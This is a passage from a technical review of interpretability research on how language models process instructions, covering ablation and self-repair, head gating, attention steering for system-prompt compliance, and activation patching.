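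*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes a way to look for a hidden backup by comparing the effect of ablating a part in the full model with its effect in a bare circuit, where only the parts thought necessary are active. A larger effect in the bare circuit suggests that a backup exists outside it. In the two-layer example, ablating layer 5 has no effect in the full model but an effect of 0.8 once layer 8 is off.

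The comparison requires a measurable effect in the bare circuit. The paper reports that the comparison exposed many missing attention parts in a toy model with redundancy. But switching off most of a network can also make the rest more fragile, so a larger effect in the bare circuit is a reason to look for a specific backup and test it, not proof that one exists.

### Self-repair

In the examples so far, the backup layer does the same thing whether or not the other layer is intact. With self-repair, a later layer changes its output in response to the ablation. McGrath and colleagues measured this in a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as the sport a person plays.

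One study compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the predicted word, with all other layers held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when the layer is ablated and later layers can respond. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also deprive later layers of information.

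Researchers ablated one layer and measured the direct effect of every later layer before and after. In one example, they ablated the attention part of layer 18. The attention part of layer 20 then contributed more than before, while other attention layers hardly changed. They call this compensation by a later layer the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.

Late feed-forward layers also responded to ablation. They normally lower the logit of the predicted word, but after an ablation they lowered it less. Suppose an attention layer adds 3 to the logit and a feed-forward layer then subtracts 1. If ablating the attention layer reduces the subtraction to 0.2, the logit falls by 2.2 instead of 3. The measured drop understates the attention layer's contribution, even though no other layer has taken over its job.

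At the middle layers, where the response was strongest, the two mechanisms together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer had contributed 2.0 to the logit, ablating it would have reduced the logit by only about 0.6.

McGrath and colleagues note that earlier work found backup heads in GPT-2 small and suggested that dropout caused them. Dropout is a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, which could train the rest to compensate. Their own model showed self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, although it may have contributed in GPT-2. The experiment covered one model and one kind of task, so the 70% figure may not apply to instructions or newer models.

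Using the direct effect alone to avoid self-repair would give little or no credit to a layer that only supplies information to a later one, such as layer 10 in the invented mechanism from earlier. ALTI-Logit has the same limitation.

Partial freezing has a similar limitation. When Zhou and colleagues blocked windows of layers, they kept the attention weights in all other layers at their original values so that later heads couldn't compensate by attending elsewhere. But freezing them would also hide layer 10's role in the invented mechanism, because the head in layer 15 would still attend to "orange" without the request. Running the test with and without frozen attention weights could reveal such a case.

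### Masking many parts at once

Some researchers search for a small set of parts that reproduces the model's output when everything else is masked, then treat the masked parts as unimportant. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can mislead. Two parts may cancel each other out, so masking both has no effect while masking either one does. For example, layer 12 might raise the logit of "orange" by 2 and layer 20 might lower it by 2. Masking both would leave the logit unchanged, even though each affects it strongly.

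A reliable test needs both single and joint ablations, because redundant layers look unimportant when removed separately, as do layers whose effects cancel out when removed together.

Bushnaq and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which the supposedly unimportant parts must be removable in any combination, wholly or partly. They point out that a weaker test could accept a lookup table as an explanation. One could invent a separate part for every text, which produces the right output for that text and is inactive for all others. Each part would pass a test with all the other parts turned off, but none would describe how the model works.

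They applied their standard to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their method splits the model's weight matrices into simple pieces. About 10,000 pieces were in use across the data, and about 205 were needed at a typical position. When they masked the unneeded pieces by random amounts, the model's prediction error rose only from 2.71 to 2.84.

Bushnaq and colleagues then used an optimiser to search for the most harmful masks, still restricted to pieces rated as unimportant. The search found combinations that random masks had missed, and the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. The researchers also doubt that networks found by learning a single mask would survive such a search, because the learning process tests only the masks it uses.

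Requiring an explanation to be robust to every possible ablation may be too strict. A search can exploit tiny interactions between parts that have no real role in the task, and Bushnaq and colleagues give a theoretical example in which this requirement would rule out a sensible explanation. They suggest requiring robustness to the ablations that researchers are likely to perform. Their results come from a very small model and pieces much smaller than layers, so they don't show how often whole layers cancel out in larger models.

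Researchers can't test every combination of layers, because a 32-layer model has more than four billion possible subsets. They can test every single layer and all 496 pairs, then sample larger groups and search for ones that impair the model when blocked or ablated. Activation patching has a similar problem, since some effects appear only when researchers restore several layers together.

### Controls for a confirming test

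If ablating four heads reduces compliance with an instruction, ablating any other four might do the same, so researchers compare the chosen set with random sets of equal size. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) does this with features, which are directions in the residual stream that an auxiliary network has learned to pick out. It compares the effect of subtracting the selected features from the stream with the effect of subtracting the same number of random ones.

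Removing the same number of features doesn't guarantee the same disturbance, because only a few of these features are active at any position and subtracting an inactive one changes nothing. Random sets should therefore also match the selected set in the size of the vector they remove. For a knockout, they should match it in the attention mass on the blocked tokens.

How the random set is drawn also matters. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* excludes the 20 highest-ranked components from its random draws. This keeps the control separate from the components under test, but also makes it less likely to include anything important. Drawing from all components of the same type and depth would be a stricter comparison. Repeating the draw many times would show how often a random set does as much damage as the chosen one.

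Blocking other tokens in the same layers tests whether the instruction itself matters or the layers are sensitive to any disturbance. In the question-last layout of Abhinandan and colleagues, blocking the same amount of random text lowered accuracy by 0.008, compared with 0.056 for the question. This control isn't possible for the image, because in a sample of prompts it took up about 2,300 tokens and the text only 65. Comparing the two layouts partly makes up for this, since blocking the image had no effect when the question came last.

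Shi and colleagues blocked different groups of tokens during the output stage and compared the effects. In $\pi_{0.5}$, blocking the image tokens lowered the success rate by 95.9 percentage points, and blocking the instruction tokens lowered it by 1.3. Blocking all the text lowered it by about 14 points on average. The text also includes a start marker and a line break, so these two tokens may account for most of the loss. Either could serve as an attention sink or a relay, so a test of an instruction should block its words and the surrounding markers separately.

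Testing the ablated model on an unrelated task can show whether the ablation caused general damage. For example, ablating layer 1 may prevent the model from completing a familiar phrase as well as from following an instruction. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, as one would expect if many later computations depend on those layers. The unrelated task should be about as hard as the main one, because a damaged model may still complete an easy task when it fails a hard one.

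Zhou and colleagues used prompts without negation as a comparison. At the starting layer that gave the best results on negated prompts, accuracy on the comparison prompts stayed close to normal, so the improvement didn't come with a general breakdown.

The advice to choose heads on one set of prompts and measure them on another also applies to layers. Suppose that blocking any of 32 layers has no real effect, but each measured change has a random error of 2 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the largest of the 32 changes will be about 4 points on average. Zhou and colleagues report the highest accuracy over all starting layers, measured on the same prompts. Selecting the best layer this way is unlikely to explain the 17-point rise in Llama 3.1 8B. But it could easily explain the 1.8-point gain in Qwen2.5 when they skipped all later layers, with the best layer chosen in the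 same way.

Choosing prompts by their outcome causes a similar problem. For their attention plots, Abhinandan and colleagues selected 150 questions that the model answered correctly with the question last and incorrectly with the question first. A knockout on these questions could only lower accuracy with the question last and only raise it with the question first, even if it only added noise. For the knockout, they instead used 250 questions chosen without regard to the model's answers.

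## What happens when attention to an instruction is blocked or strengthened

### Masking the prompt from one layer onwards

Once a model has copied an instruction into later tokens, it should keep following the instruction even if the remaining layers can't attend to it. Sia, Mueller and Duh used this idea in *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?* (2024) to look for the layer by which several open models had taken in a task.

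Sia and colleagues tested models mainly on translation, and also on writing Python programs. Each translation prompt contained an instruction ("Translate from English to French:"), five translated sentences as examples and a new sentence to translate, separated by the neutral labels "Q:" and "A:". The researchers picked a layer $j$ and, from that layer to the last, stopped every later position from attending either to the examples alone or to both the instruction and the examples. They then moved $j$ up one layer at a time and scored the output.

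When the mask began in an early layer, the models hardly translated at all. Moving its start up through a few middle layers raised the score by more than 80% of its ceiling, and masks that started in later layers had little effect.

| Model | Layers | Task | Masking did little harm from about layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 32 | Translation | 25 |
| BLOOM 3B | 30 | Translation | 15 to 20 |
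| Llama 3.1 8B, with and without instruction training | 32 | Translation into French | 14 to 16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with and without instruction training | 32 | Translation into English | 13 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 30 | Python programs | 19 |

The number of examples hardly affected this layer in GPT-Neo and BLOOM. Llama 2, which wrote poor programs, showed a gradual rise on that task instead of a jump. Sia and colleagues couldn't explain the differences between models by size or architecture.

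A control experiment masked the sentence to be translated. In the Llama 3.1 models, the score began to rise at a much later layer and often levelled off only a few layers before the end. The upper layers therefore still needed the sentence after they no longer needed the task description.

The test only shows that attending to the instruction in the first half of the network is enough for Llama 3.1 to follow it. Attending to it in the upper layers alone might also be enough, which masking from the first layer upwards would test. The model can also keep attending to the instruction as it generates output, because every new token passes through the lower layers.

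The results also bear more on examples than on instructions. GPT-Neo and BLOOM scored almost zero when given an instruction without examples, and none of the masking conditions hid the instruction while leaving the examples visible. When the mask hid only the examples and began in an early layer, the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 translated better than the version without that training, which is the clearest sign that the instruction had an effect.

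In a separate test, Sia and colleagues switched off all the attention in one layer at a time. GPT-Neo's performance fell most around layers 10 to 15, and removing any single layer after that did little harm. Masking the prompt in all layers from 15 upwards still reduced performance somewhat, which suggests that several upper layers could perform the same function. BLOOM, by contrast, depended on single attention layers up to about layer 26, well after it had stopped relying on the instruction and examples. Those later layers were presumably attending to something else, such as the sentence to be translated.

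### Learning which heads a task needs

Sia and colleagues also trained an on/off switch for every head of GPT-Neo and BLOOM, and found that translation could do without only about 10% of the heads. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, developed a related method that sorts heads by their effect on a task. It multiplies the output of each head by a gate between 0 and 1 and learns the gates while the model's own weights stay fixed:

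$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\ell,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell h})$$

The first term is small when the right text $y$ is likely. In the second, $\sigma^{-1}$ is a function that grows with the gate, clipped to keep its influence weak. Training takes three steps:

1. With $\lambda = 0$, adjust all the gates to make the right text as likely as possible.
2. From there, continue with a positive $\lambda$, which nudges every gate towards 1. The result is $G^+$.
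3. Return to the end of step 1 and continue with a negative $\lambda$, which nudges every gate towards 0. The result is $G^-$.

If a head doesn't affect the task, its gate goes wherever the nudge takes it. If it does, the first term resists the nudge.

| Class of head | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score | Effect of ablating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | $G^-$ | Performance falls |
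| Interfering | Low | Low | $1-G^+$ | Performance rises |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | $G^+(1-G^-)$ | Little change |

A head with $G^+ = 0.9$ and $G^- = 0.1$ has an irrelevance score of 0.81. One passage in the paper swaps the two matrices in the formula for this score, which would give 0.01 and must be a mistake. When Nam and colleagues ablated the highest-scoring heads of each class, performance changed in the predicted direction.

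In tests of the method on Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, more than 60% of heads were irrelevant for questions about syntax and common sense, and about a quarter were facilitating. For mathematics, about half were facilitating.

A head's class often changes from one fit to another. Nam and colleagues repeated each fit with ten random seeds. In the instruction-trained 3B model, 72.8% of heads were facilitating for syntax in at least one fit, but only 0.7% were facilitating in all ten. Redundancy explains this well. If either of two heads is enough for the task, the nudge towards 0 can remove one but not both, and which one remains depends on the random seed. A single fit therefore finds one set of heads that can do the task, but other sets may do it equally well.

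### Separating instructions from examples

To find heads specific to instructions, Nam and colleagues wrote the same six word tasks, such as giving the plural of a noun, in two formats. One had ten worked examples and no instruction. The other had an instruction and one example. They then trained a single set of gates to preserve performance on one format and destroy it on the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}}(G) = \mathcal{L}(G;\ \text{format to keep}) - \mathcal{L}(G;\ \text{format to suppress})$$

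They trained on five tasks and tested on the sixth, using the 3B model. These are the accuracies when forming plurals was the sixth task:

| Gates trained to suppress | Ten examples | Instruction and one example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 98% | 98% |
| The instruction format | 92% | 0% |
| The ten-example format | 0% | 21% |

The first set of gates separates the formats almost perfectly, but the second also greatly reduces performance on the format it was supposed to preserve. Performance on the preserved format held up in four of the six tasks when that format was the ten examples, and in three when it was the instruction. Nam and colleagues conclude that following instructions and learning from examples may rely on separable heads, to a degree that depends on the task.

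The gates generalised to a task they weren't trained on, so they can't have worked only by suppressing the vocabulary of the training tasks. But the objective rewards any way of making the right answer unlikely in one format, and the formats also differ in length and layout. A head that helps the model handle a long list of question-and-answer pairs could therefore be mistaken for one that helps it learn from examples.

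The instruction format also includes a single example, which makes the result harder to interpret. If the first set of gates had removed only the instruction, the model could still have tried to work out the task from the example. An accuracy of 0% may mean that one example isn't enough, or that the gates also blocked its use. Testing the original model on the example without any instruction would help to distinguish these explanations. Even if it did, the result wouldn't show that the suppressed heads attend to the instruction itself, because a gate, like an ablation, affects everything a head writes.

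### Attention to a long instruction and the effect of masking it

Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, used both attention profiles and masking to study one model, Gemma 2 2B. The task was to label online comments with any of five categories, such as "insult" and "threat". They started from a short instruction and improved on it in three ways. GEPA, which has a language model rewrite the instruction and keeps versions that score well, produced a text of about 1,850 tokens. Prompt tuning learned vectors that enter the model at the input, like extra tokens. Prefix tuning learned keys and values that heads could attend to in every layer.

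| What the method added | Average attention at the position studied | After masking it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten instruction, about 1,850 tokens | Mostly on the opening task statement and the closing format rule | Accuracy slightly below that of the short instruction |
| 20 learned input vectors | 0.25 in layer 7, 0.02 in the last layer | Accuracy back to the starting level |
| 500 learned keys and values in every layer | Rising through the layers from 0.52 to 0.94 | Accuracy back to the starting level |

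The last two rows show that the size of the attention mass doesn't reliably indicate how much a model depends on the learned vectors. In the last layer, one model gave the vectors 2% of its attention and the other gave them 94%, but each lost its whole gain when it couldn't attend to them. The 2% would make sense if the comment's own tokens took in information from the vectors in layer 7 and passed it on. The two models differ in their number of vectors and random seeds, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the method.

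The profile suggests that the model paid little attention to the long category definitions in the middle of the rewritten instruction, and the scores fit this. When the labels had to be in a fixed order, the rewritten instruction scored 0.62 and the short one 0.28. When order didn't count, they scored 0.66 and 0.61. Most of the improvement therefore came from the form of the answer, which the closing rule governs.

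However, Aleksandrov and colleagues masked the instruction as a whole, and they describe the profile as purely descriptive. Testing whether the definitions matter would require masking only the definitions, then only the closing rule. The first lines of a prompt may also attract attention because of their position. The rewritten text had replaced the short instruction, so masking the rewritten text left the model with only the list of labels and the fixed output rules that every version of the prompt included. This helps explain the drop to slightly below the starting level.

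### Raising attention in every layer

Researchers who want to improve a model's compliance can turn the experiment round and add attention to the instruction. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2026), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, do this with a rule that steps in only when attention is low. At position $i$, let $\psi_i$ be a head's attention mass on the instruction and $\psi^*$ the target. If $\psi_i$ is below the target, their method, SpotLight, increases the score of each instruction token $j$ before the softmax:

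$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} + \ln\frac{\psi^*}{\psi_i}, \qquad \psi_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{\psi^*}{1-\psi_i+\psi^*}$$

With the target of 0.1 used throughout, a head that would otherwise give the instruction 0.02 of its attention gives it about 0.093. Attention to every instruction token grows by the same factor, so the tokens keep their relative weights.

SpotLight applies the rule to every head in every layer, so there is no need to find out which heads matter. PASTA, an older method, first steers one head at a time on a set of test prompts and then adds a fixed bias to the heads that responded best. Venkateswaran and Contractor compared the two on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that software can check, such as a minimum number of words. Seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters obeyed every instruction on an average of 43% of prompts without steering, 44% with PASTA and 51% with SpotLight.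 In five-turn conversations, accuracy fell by an average of 18.2% without steering and 9.3% with it.

The two methods also differ in how much attention they add, so this doesn't show that choosing heads is pointless. A gain from steering every layer also can't be traced to any single layer.

Emphasis can also help models use facts. On questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, raising attention to the relevant facts increased Llama 3.1 8B's share of exact answers from 0.54 to 0.59. But more attention didn't help models meet requests to be helpful or supportive, and setting the attention target extremely high made the output incoherent.

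Even a modest target can force heads to attend to an instruction they would normally almost ignore. An idle head may put 0.99 of its attention on the first token and 0.001 on an instruction further on. SpotLight raises the instruction's share to 0.091, a ninetyfold increase. If the head adds useful information as a result, it does so through a route the unmodified model hardly used.

### Scaling what the heads copy

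When a user's request contradicts the system prompt, the model is supposed to follow the system prompt, a ranking known as the instruction hierarchy. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, enforce this ranking with V-Steer, a method that scales the value vectors of the two competing instructions and leaves the attention weights unchanged.

It first processes the prompt normally and notes the token $y$ that the model is about to write. For each head, it computes how much each instruction adds directly to the logit of that token:

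$$\phi^{\ell h}_S = \sum_{j \in S} a^{\ell h}_{nj}\,\big(x_j W_V^{\ell h} W_O^{\ell h}\big)\cdot r_y$$

where $r_y$ is the vector that turns the final residual stream into the logit of $y$. If the user's instruction contributes more than the system prompt by some margin, V-Steer selects the head, multiplies the system prompt's value vectors by $1+\gamma_+$ and multiplies those of the user's instruction by $1-\gamma_-$. With invented factors of 2 and 0.5, contributions of 0.2 from the system prompt and 0.8 from the user would both become 0.4. The selection can include heads from any layer and changes from prompt to prompt.

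Zeng and colleagues tested this on prompts whose two instructions can't both be satisfied, such as answering in English and answering in French. The table shows how often the models obeyed the system prompt in the simplest version of the test:

| Model | Unmodified | With V-Steer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.1% | 74.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.2% | 83.2% |

In a version with a different framing, adding the sentence "You must always follow this constraint" to the system prompt raised the 70B model's compliance from 4.9% to 31.7%, while V-Steer raised it to 92.0%.

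V-Steer makes its edit after the model has processed the prompt. Relay tokens in the prompt therefore keep whatever information they had already absorbed, and the edit changes only what later tokens receive when they attend to the two instructions. This late change can still reverse the outcome, which suggests that the system prompt was available in usable form when the models disobeyed it. In the earlier example, this would mean that the ignored instruction "reply only in French" had been outweighed rather than lost.

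Editing the stored values also barely slows the model. Methods that change attention weights have to build the full attention matrix at every step, which optimised software avoids. Zeng and colleagues put the resulting slowdown at up to 2.4 times. V-Steer does, however, require as input which passages conflict and which one should take priority. It also selects heads only by their direct contribution to the first output token, so it can miss heads that supply information to later layers.

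The same edit can also make a model less likely to follow the more authoritative of two instructions. In another test, both instructions came from the user, but one cited a higher authority, such as a chief executive rather than an intern. Llama 3.1 8B followed the more authoritative instruction in 42.1% of cases. When Zeng and colleagues used V-Steer to suppress that instruction and boost the other, the figure fell to 14.9%.

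### Adding a separate route at different depths

A third approach adds new attention layers to the model. Li (2026), in *System-Prompt Anchoring with Cross-Attention Layers*, inserts extra blocks after selected layers of a frozen model. In each block, every position forms a query, but the keys and values come only from the system prompt, so all of the block's attention goes to the system prompt. A small feed-forward network follows. The blocks initially add nothing, and Li trains them on 50,000 general examples.

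Li tried ten placements in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers. A few blocks spread over the late layers generally gave the best results for their size, while early or densely packed blocks did badly on several tests. However, the best depth varied across IFEval, function calling and two security tests.

In a larger test, Li used one of the late placements in Llama 3.1 8B and compared it with a control that had the same number of new parameters at the same layers but no special access to the system prompt. In the table, SysBench measures compliance with system prompts over several turns, and IH-Challenge measures it when instructions conflict. The last two rows show how often attacks succeeded, so lower is better.

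| Test (%) | Unmodified model | Control | Cross-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 61.7 | 69.1 |
| SysBench | 60.8 | 42.3 | 58.6 |
| IH-Challenge | 11.1 | 12.0 | 14.1 |
| Attacks with many harmful examples | 10.0 | 38.1 | 25.0 |
| Attacks hidden in tool outputs | 82.0 | 71.6 | 81.9 |

The version with the blocks scored much higher than the control on IFEval and SysBench, but both scored lower than the unmodified model. Most of the benefit therefore came from a smaller drop in scores after the extra training. Compliance when instructions conflicted rose three percentage points above the unmodified model's, but attacks with many harmful examples succeeded more than twice as often.

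Li also measured how much each block changed the residual stream. When the blocks filled a stretch of neighbouring layers, the first block made a large change, the middle ones made smaller changes, and the changes grew again towards the end of the stretch. This happened whether the stretch was the first or the middle third of the network. The size of the changes thus depended partly on where Li had put the blocks, so it would be a poor guide to where the original model uses its system prompt. Dense early blocks also made large changes without performing well. Li trained each version only once, so small differences between placements may be due to chance.

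### When more attention didn't help

Chen and colleagues compared HIPO, their training method for system-prompt compliance, with two methods that act on attention. Split-Softmax shifts attention towards the system prompt while the model writes. FocalLoRA looks for heads whose attention differs between prompts with and without a conflict, then trains those heads to attend to the system prompt. These are the compliance scores, as judged by another language model, on prompts where the user's request contradicts the system prompt:

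| Method | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Phi-3 3.8B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Split-Softmax | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| FocalLoRA | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| HIPO | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

Split-Softmax left compliance almost unchanged in four models and lowered it in the fifth. FocalLoRA lowered compliance in all five and also made replies less useful to the user in four. Chen and colleagues conclude that changing attention is often not enough to change how a model decides between conflicting instructions.

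The comparison gives HIPO an advantage because it was trained on scores from the same kind of judge that later graded it, although Chen and colleagues report that other judges agreed. They also ran the rival methods themselves, and those methods might have done better with other settings. Still, if low attention to the system prompt were the main reason models disobey it, both methods should have produced at least a consistent improvement.

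The gains from SpotLight and V-Steer don't contradict this. IFEval mostly tests whether a model remembers a constraint, and extra attention may help more with forgotten constraints than with conflicting instructions. V-Steer did succeed when instructions conflicted, but it weakened the user's instruction as well as strengthening the system prompt. A direct comparison would run all these methods on the same models and prompts, with and without suppressing the competing instruction.

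### Influence and reliance

A layer can be a good place to influence a model even if the unmodified model makes little use of the instruction there. Suppose a late head gives the instruction an attention weight of 0.01, which adds 0.2 to the logit of an obedient first token, but the disobedient alternative still leads by 1. If a researcher blocks the head from attending to the instruction, the lead grows to 1.2 and the model disobeys as before. If the researcher instead raises the weight to 0.10 and the head's other contributions stay the same, the head adds 2.0 and the obedient token leads by 0.8, so the model obeys.

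In the translation experiments, Llama 3.1 8B no longer needed to attend to the instruction and examples after about the middle of the network. Li nevertheless placed new routes to the system prompt in the same model's late layers, and they beat the control on several tests. The tasks differ, so the comparison isn't strict, but both findings can be true because system-prompt tokens keep their residual streams up to the last layer. A trained block can learn to extract information from them that the original late heads leave unused.

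The layers where training works best can also depend on what the training changes. Sia and colleagues trained a small addition to the attention output of one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 8B, using sentence pairs without an instruction. The most useful layers were in the early to middle part of the network, between about 10 and 15 with 400 pairs and English as the target language. Masking stopped hurting performance at around the same point. In Li's smaller model, additions in late layers generally worked best. Both experiments measure where a particular change is effective, without blocking anything the original model does.

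A layer can matter even if strengthening its attention to the instruction has no effect. A head that already gives the instruction 0.9 of its attention can increase that share by at most a ninth, even if the model depends on that head completely. When a method steers every layer, the harm from boosting interfering heads can also hide the benefit from boosting others.

A researcher can test whether a model relies on the heads that a steering method selects by blocking only those heads from attending to the instruction. This test uses prompts that the unmodified model obeys. If compliance falls further than when the researcher blocks other heads with the same attention mass on the instruction, the model was using the selected heads. For prompts that the model disobeys, the researcher can instead use the method to boost attention to neutral text of the same length in the same heads, as a control.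 If compliance improves there too, that would suggest that the extra attention to the instruction worked by reducing attention to the competing text.

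## Reading out and swapping internal states layer by layer

Blocking or boosting attention changes what information a position receives from the instruction. Researchers can also decode the residual stream with a probe, or copy it from one run to another by activation patching. Both methods produce a curve over the layers, and the two curves can differ greatly for the same position.

### What a probe can show

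To build a probe for one layer and one position, a researcher runs the model on many prompts, saves the residual stream $x$ at that position and labels each copy with the property of interest. If the property has two values, such as "fruit" and "glyph", a linear probe computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for one value and close to 0 for the other. The model's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures how often the probe is right on new prompts, and repeats the procedure for every layer.

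High probe accuracy shows that a linear classifier can detect a difference in the stream between the two instructions, but not that the model responds to it. Suppose that asking for "fruit" instead of "glyph" changes a single entry of the colon's stream, and that all later weight matrices multiply this entry by zero. The probe is right every time, but the entry has no effect on the answer. Real networks are less clear-cut, but a stream with 4,096 entries can hold many differences that have little effect on later layers.

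A probe may also succeed by picking up traces of the instruction's wording. For example, instructions to name a colour and to name an antonym contain different words, and a trace of those words is enough to tell the instructions apart. Low accuracy is ambiguous too, because the information may be spread over several positions or be in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

### What a patch can show

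Activation patching tests whether a difference between two states affects the output. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt $S$ and saves its residual streams, then runs it on a base prompt $B$ of the same length. At layer $\ell$, the saved streams replace the base prompt's own streams at a chosen set of positions $\mathcal{M}$:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{\ell} = \begin{cases} x_i^{\ell}(S) & \text{if } i \in \mathcal{M} \\ x_i^{\ell}(B) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

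The remaining layers run as usual. If the model now gives the source prompt's answer, the streams at those positions were enough to determine it from that layer on.

A patch at layer 10 replaces everything the first ten layers have written at that position. It therefore shows where the decisive information is after layer 10, not what layer 10 itself does. Finding the layer that moved the information there requires comparing patches at neighbouring layers and positions.

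When the two prompts differ in only one word, the architecture fixes both ends of each curve before anyone runs the experiment. This assumes that the model answers both prompts correctly:

| Patched position | Before the first layer | After the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Content ahead of the keyword | No effect | No effect |
| Keyword | Source answer | No effect |
| Answer position | No effect | Source answer |

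Patching the keyword before the first layer is the same as retyping it in the prompt. After the last layer, the prediction depends only on the residual stream at the answer position, so a patch anywhere else has no effect. Because the results at both ends are known in advance, the experiment can show only at which layers and how quickly each curve changes.

### Where one keyword stops mattering

Pola and Balasubramanian used such pairs of prompts to look for the layer at which a model begins to carry out an instruction. They tested three instruction-trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on three tasks:

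- return the value of a named field in a two-line record
- name the person who wanted to go to a given place, after reading that one person suggested the park and another the river
- return the first or last letter of a given word

Within each pair, only the keyword differed, such as "park" and "river" or "first" and "last". All answers were single tokens.

For each layer, they patched the keyword's stream and computed the flip rate, the share of the $N$ prompts for which the most likely answer $\hat{y}$ became the source answer $y_S$:

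$$F_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_\ell^{(n)} = y_S^{(n)}\right]$$

A patch that makes the model give some third answer doesn't count as a flip. To get a single layer from the curve, they fitted two constant levels with one break between them, leaving at least two layers on each side:

$$k^* = \arg\min_k \left[\sum_{\ell \le k}\big(F_\ell - \bar{F}_{\le k}\big)^2 + \sum_{\ell > k}\big(F_\ell - \bar{F}_{>k}\big)^2\right]$$

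Here $\bar{F}_{\le k}$ and $\bar{F}_{>k}$ are the average flip rates for layers up to $k$ and layers after $k$. They call $k^*$ the instruction onset and interpret it as the point where the model shifts from reading the prompt to carrying out the task.

In every task and model, the flip rate was high in the early layers and fell towards zero after the onset. The plots show the onset layers only as bars, without numbers, and the paper doesn't give the dataset sizes. In their text, Pola and Balasubramanian describe the onset as consistent across the Llama models, but in a caption they say it varies between tasks and models.

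The fit would return an onset for any curve, even one with no sudden drop. If the flip rate of a 16-layer model fell in a straight line from 1 to 0, the fit would place the break after layer 8, with average flip rates of 0.77 before it and 0.23 after it. The full curves therefore matter more than the fitted break, and Pola and Balasubramanian describe the drop in theirs as sharp. A range for the break, computed from repeated random samples of the prompts, would show how precise the estimate is.

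They also patched tokens from the content as a control, to rule out effects of token position or of patching in general, and found a flip rate of zero in all layers. The content comes before the keyword, so its streams are the same in both runs and the patch changes nothing. The result therefore confirms only that the software works. Patching tokens of the format directive would be more informative, because they come after the keyword and their streams can differ.

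In Llama 3.1 8B, patching the last token of the prompt had almost no effect before the onset. The flip rate then rose, but it peaked below the level reached by patching the keyword. Pola and Balasubramanian suggest that the instruction has a weaker, more compressed influence at this position. This explanation can't hold at the end of the network, where the last token's stream alone determines the prediction and the flip rate should equal the model's accuracy on the source prompts. The shortfall probably comes from the set-up. For example, they may have patched the input of the last layer instead of its output, or a chat template may have added tokens after the one they patched.

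### When reading ends and execution begins

A patch at the keyword stops working once other positions have picked up enough of the original request to determine the answer. The onset therefore marks roughly when the model no longer depends on the keyword's own position. Execution could begin well before or well after this point, as two invented models show:

| Event | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
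| The keyword position finds "orange" in the record | Layer 4 | Never |
| Later positions copy from the keyword | The answer, in layer 10 | The request, in layer 10 |
| The colon finds "orange" in the record | Never | Layer 20 |
| Measured onset | About layer 10 | About layer 10 |

Model A does the lookup six layers before the onset, and model B does it ten layers after. To tell them apart, a researcher could give the source prompt a different record. Suppose the base prompt contains "glyph: sigma", "fruit: orange" and a request for the fruit, while the source prompt contains "glyph: tau", "fruit: plum" and a request for the glyph. If patching the keyword's stream at layer 8 produces "sigma", the stream contained the request, which the model then applied to the base record. If the patch produces "tau", the stream already contained the answer.

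Pola and Balasubramanian also infer from the near-zero flip rates that later layers don't read the keyword again. But after the patch, the keyword position holds "glyph" while tokens that read it earlier still hold "fruit". A late head could attend to both, and the model could still answer "orange" because the older copies outweigh the new one. Blocking attention tests this more directly. In the translation experiments by Sia and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B needed little further access to its instruction and examples after about layer 14 to 16. Running both tests on the same prompts would show whether this point coincides with the onset.

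Pola and Balasubramanian also tested a harder version of the task with two steps, selecting a field and giving the first letter of its value. In one prompt, the colour is "indigo" and the animal is "camel", so changing the selector from "color" to "animal" changes the answer from "i" to "c". The onset was at about the same depth as for one step, which they take as evidence that added complexity doesn't move the instruction's location deeper.

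The two prompts differ only in the selector. Both contain the same first-letter rule, so the patch can't show when the model reads or applies that rule. If the curve measures when the selector's information leaves its own position, a second step that happens elsewhere shouldn't move the onset. If the keyword position worked out the whole answer before passing it on, an extra step would be more likely to delay the onset. The two-step results therefore fit model B better than model A, though only the patch with a different record would test this directly.

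### A digest at the end of the instruction

Bigoulaeva and colleagues looked for an eager digest, meaning one built before the material arrives. They looked in the last token of the instruction, which was always a full stop or a colon. They tested OLMo-2, an open model family that includes the base model, a version after supervised training on instructions, and a version trained further on preferences between replies.

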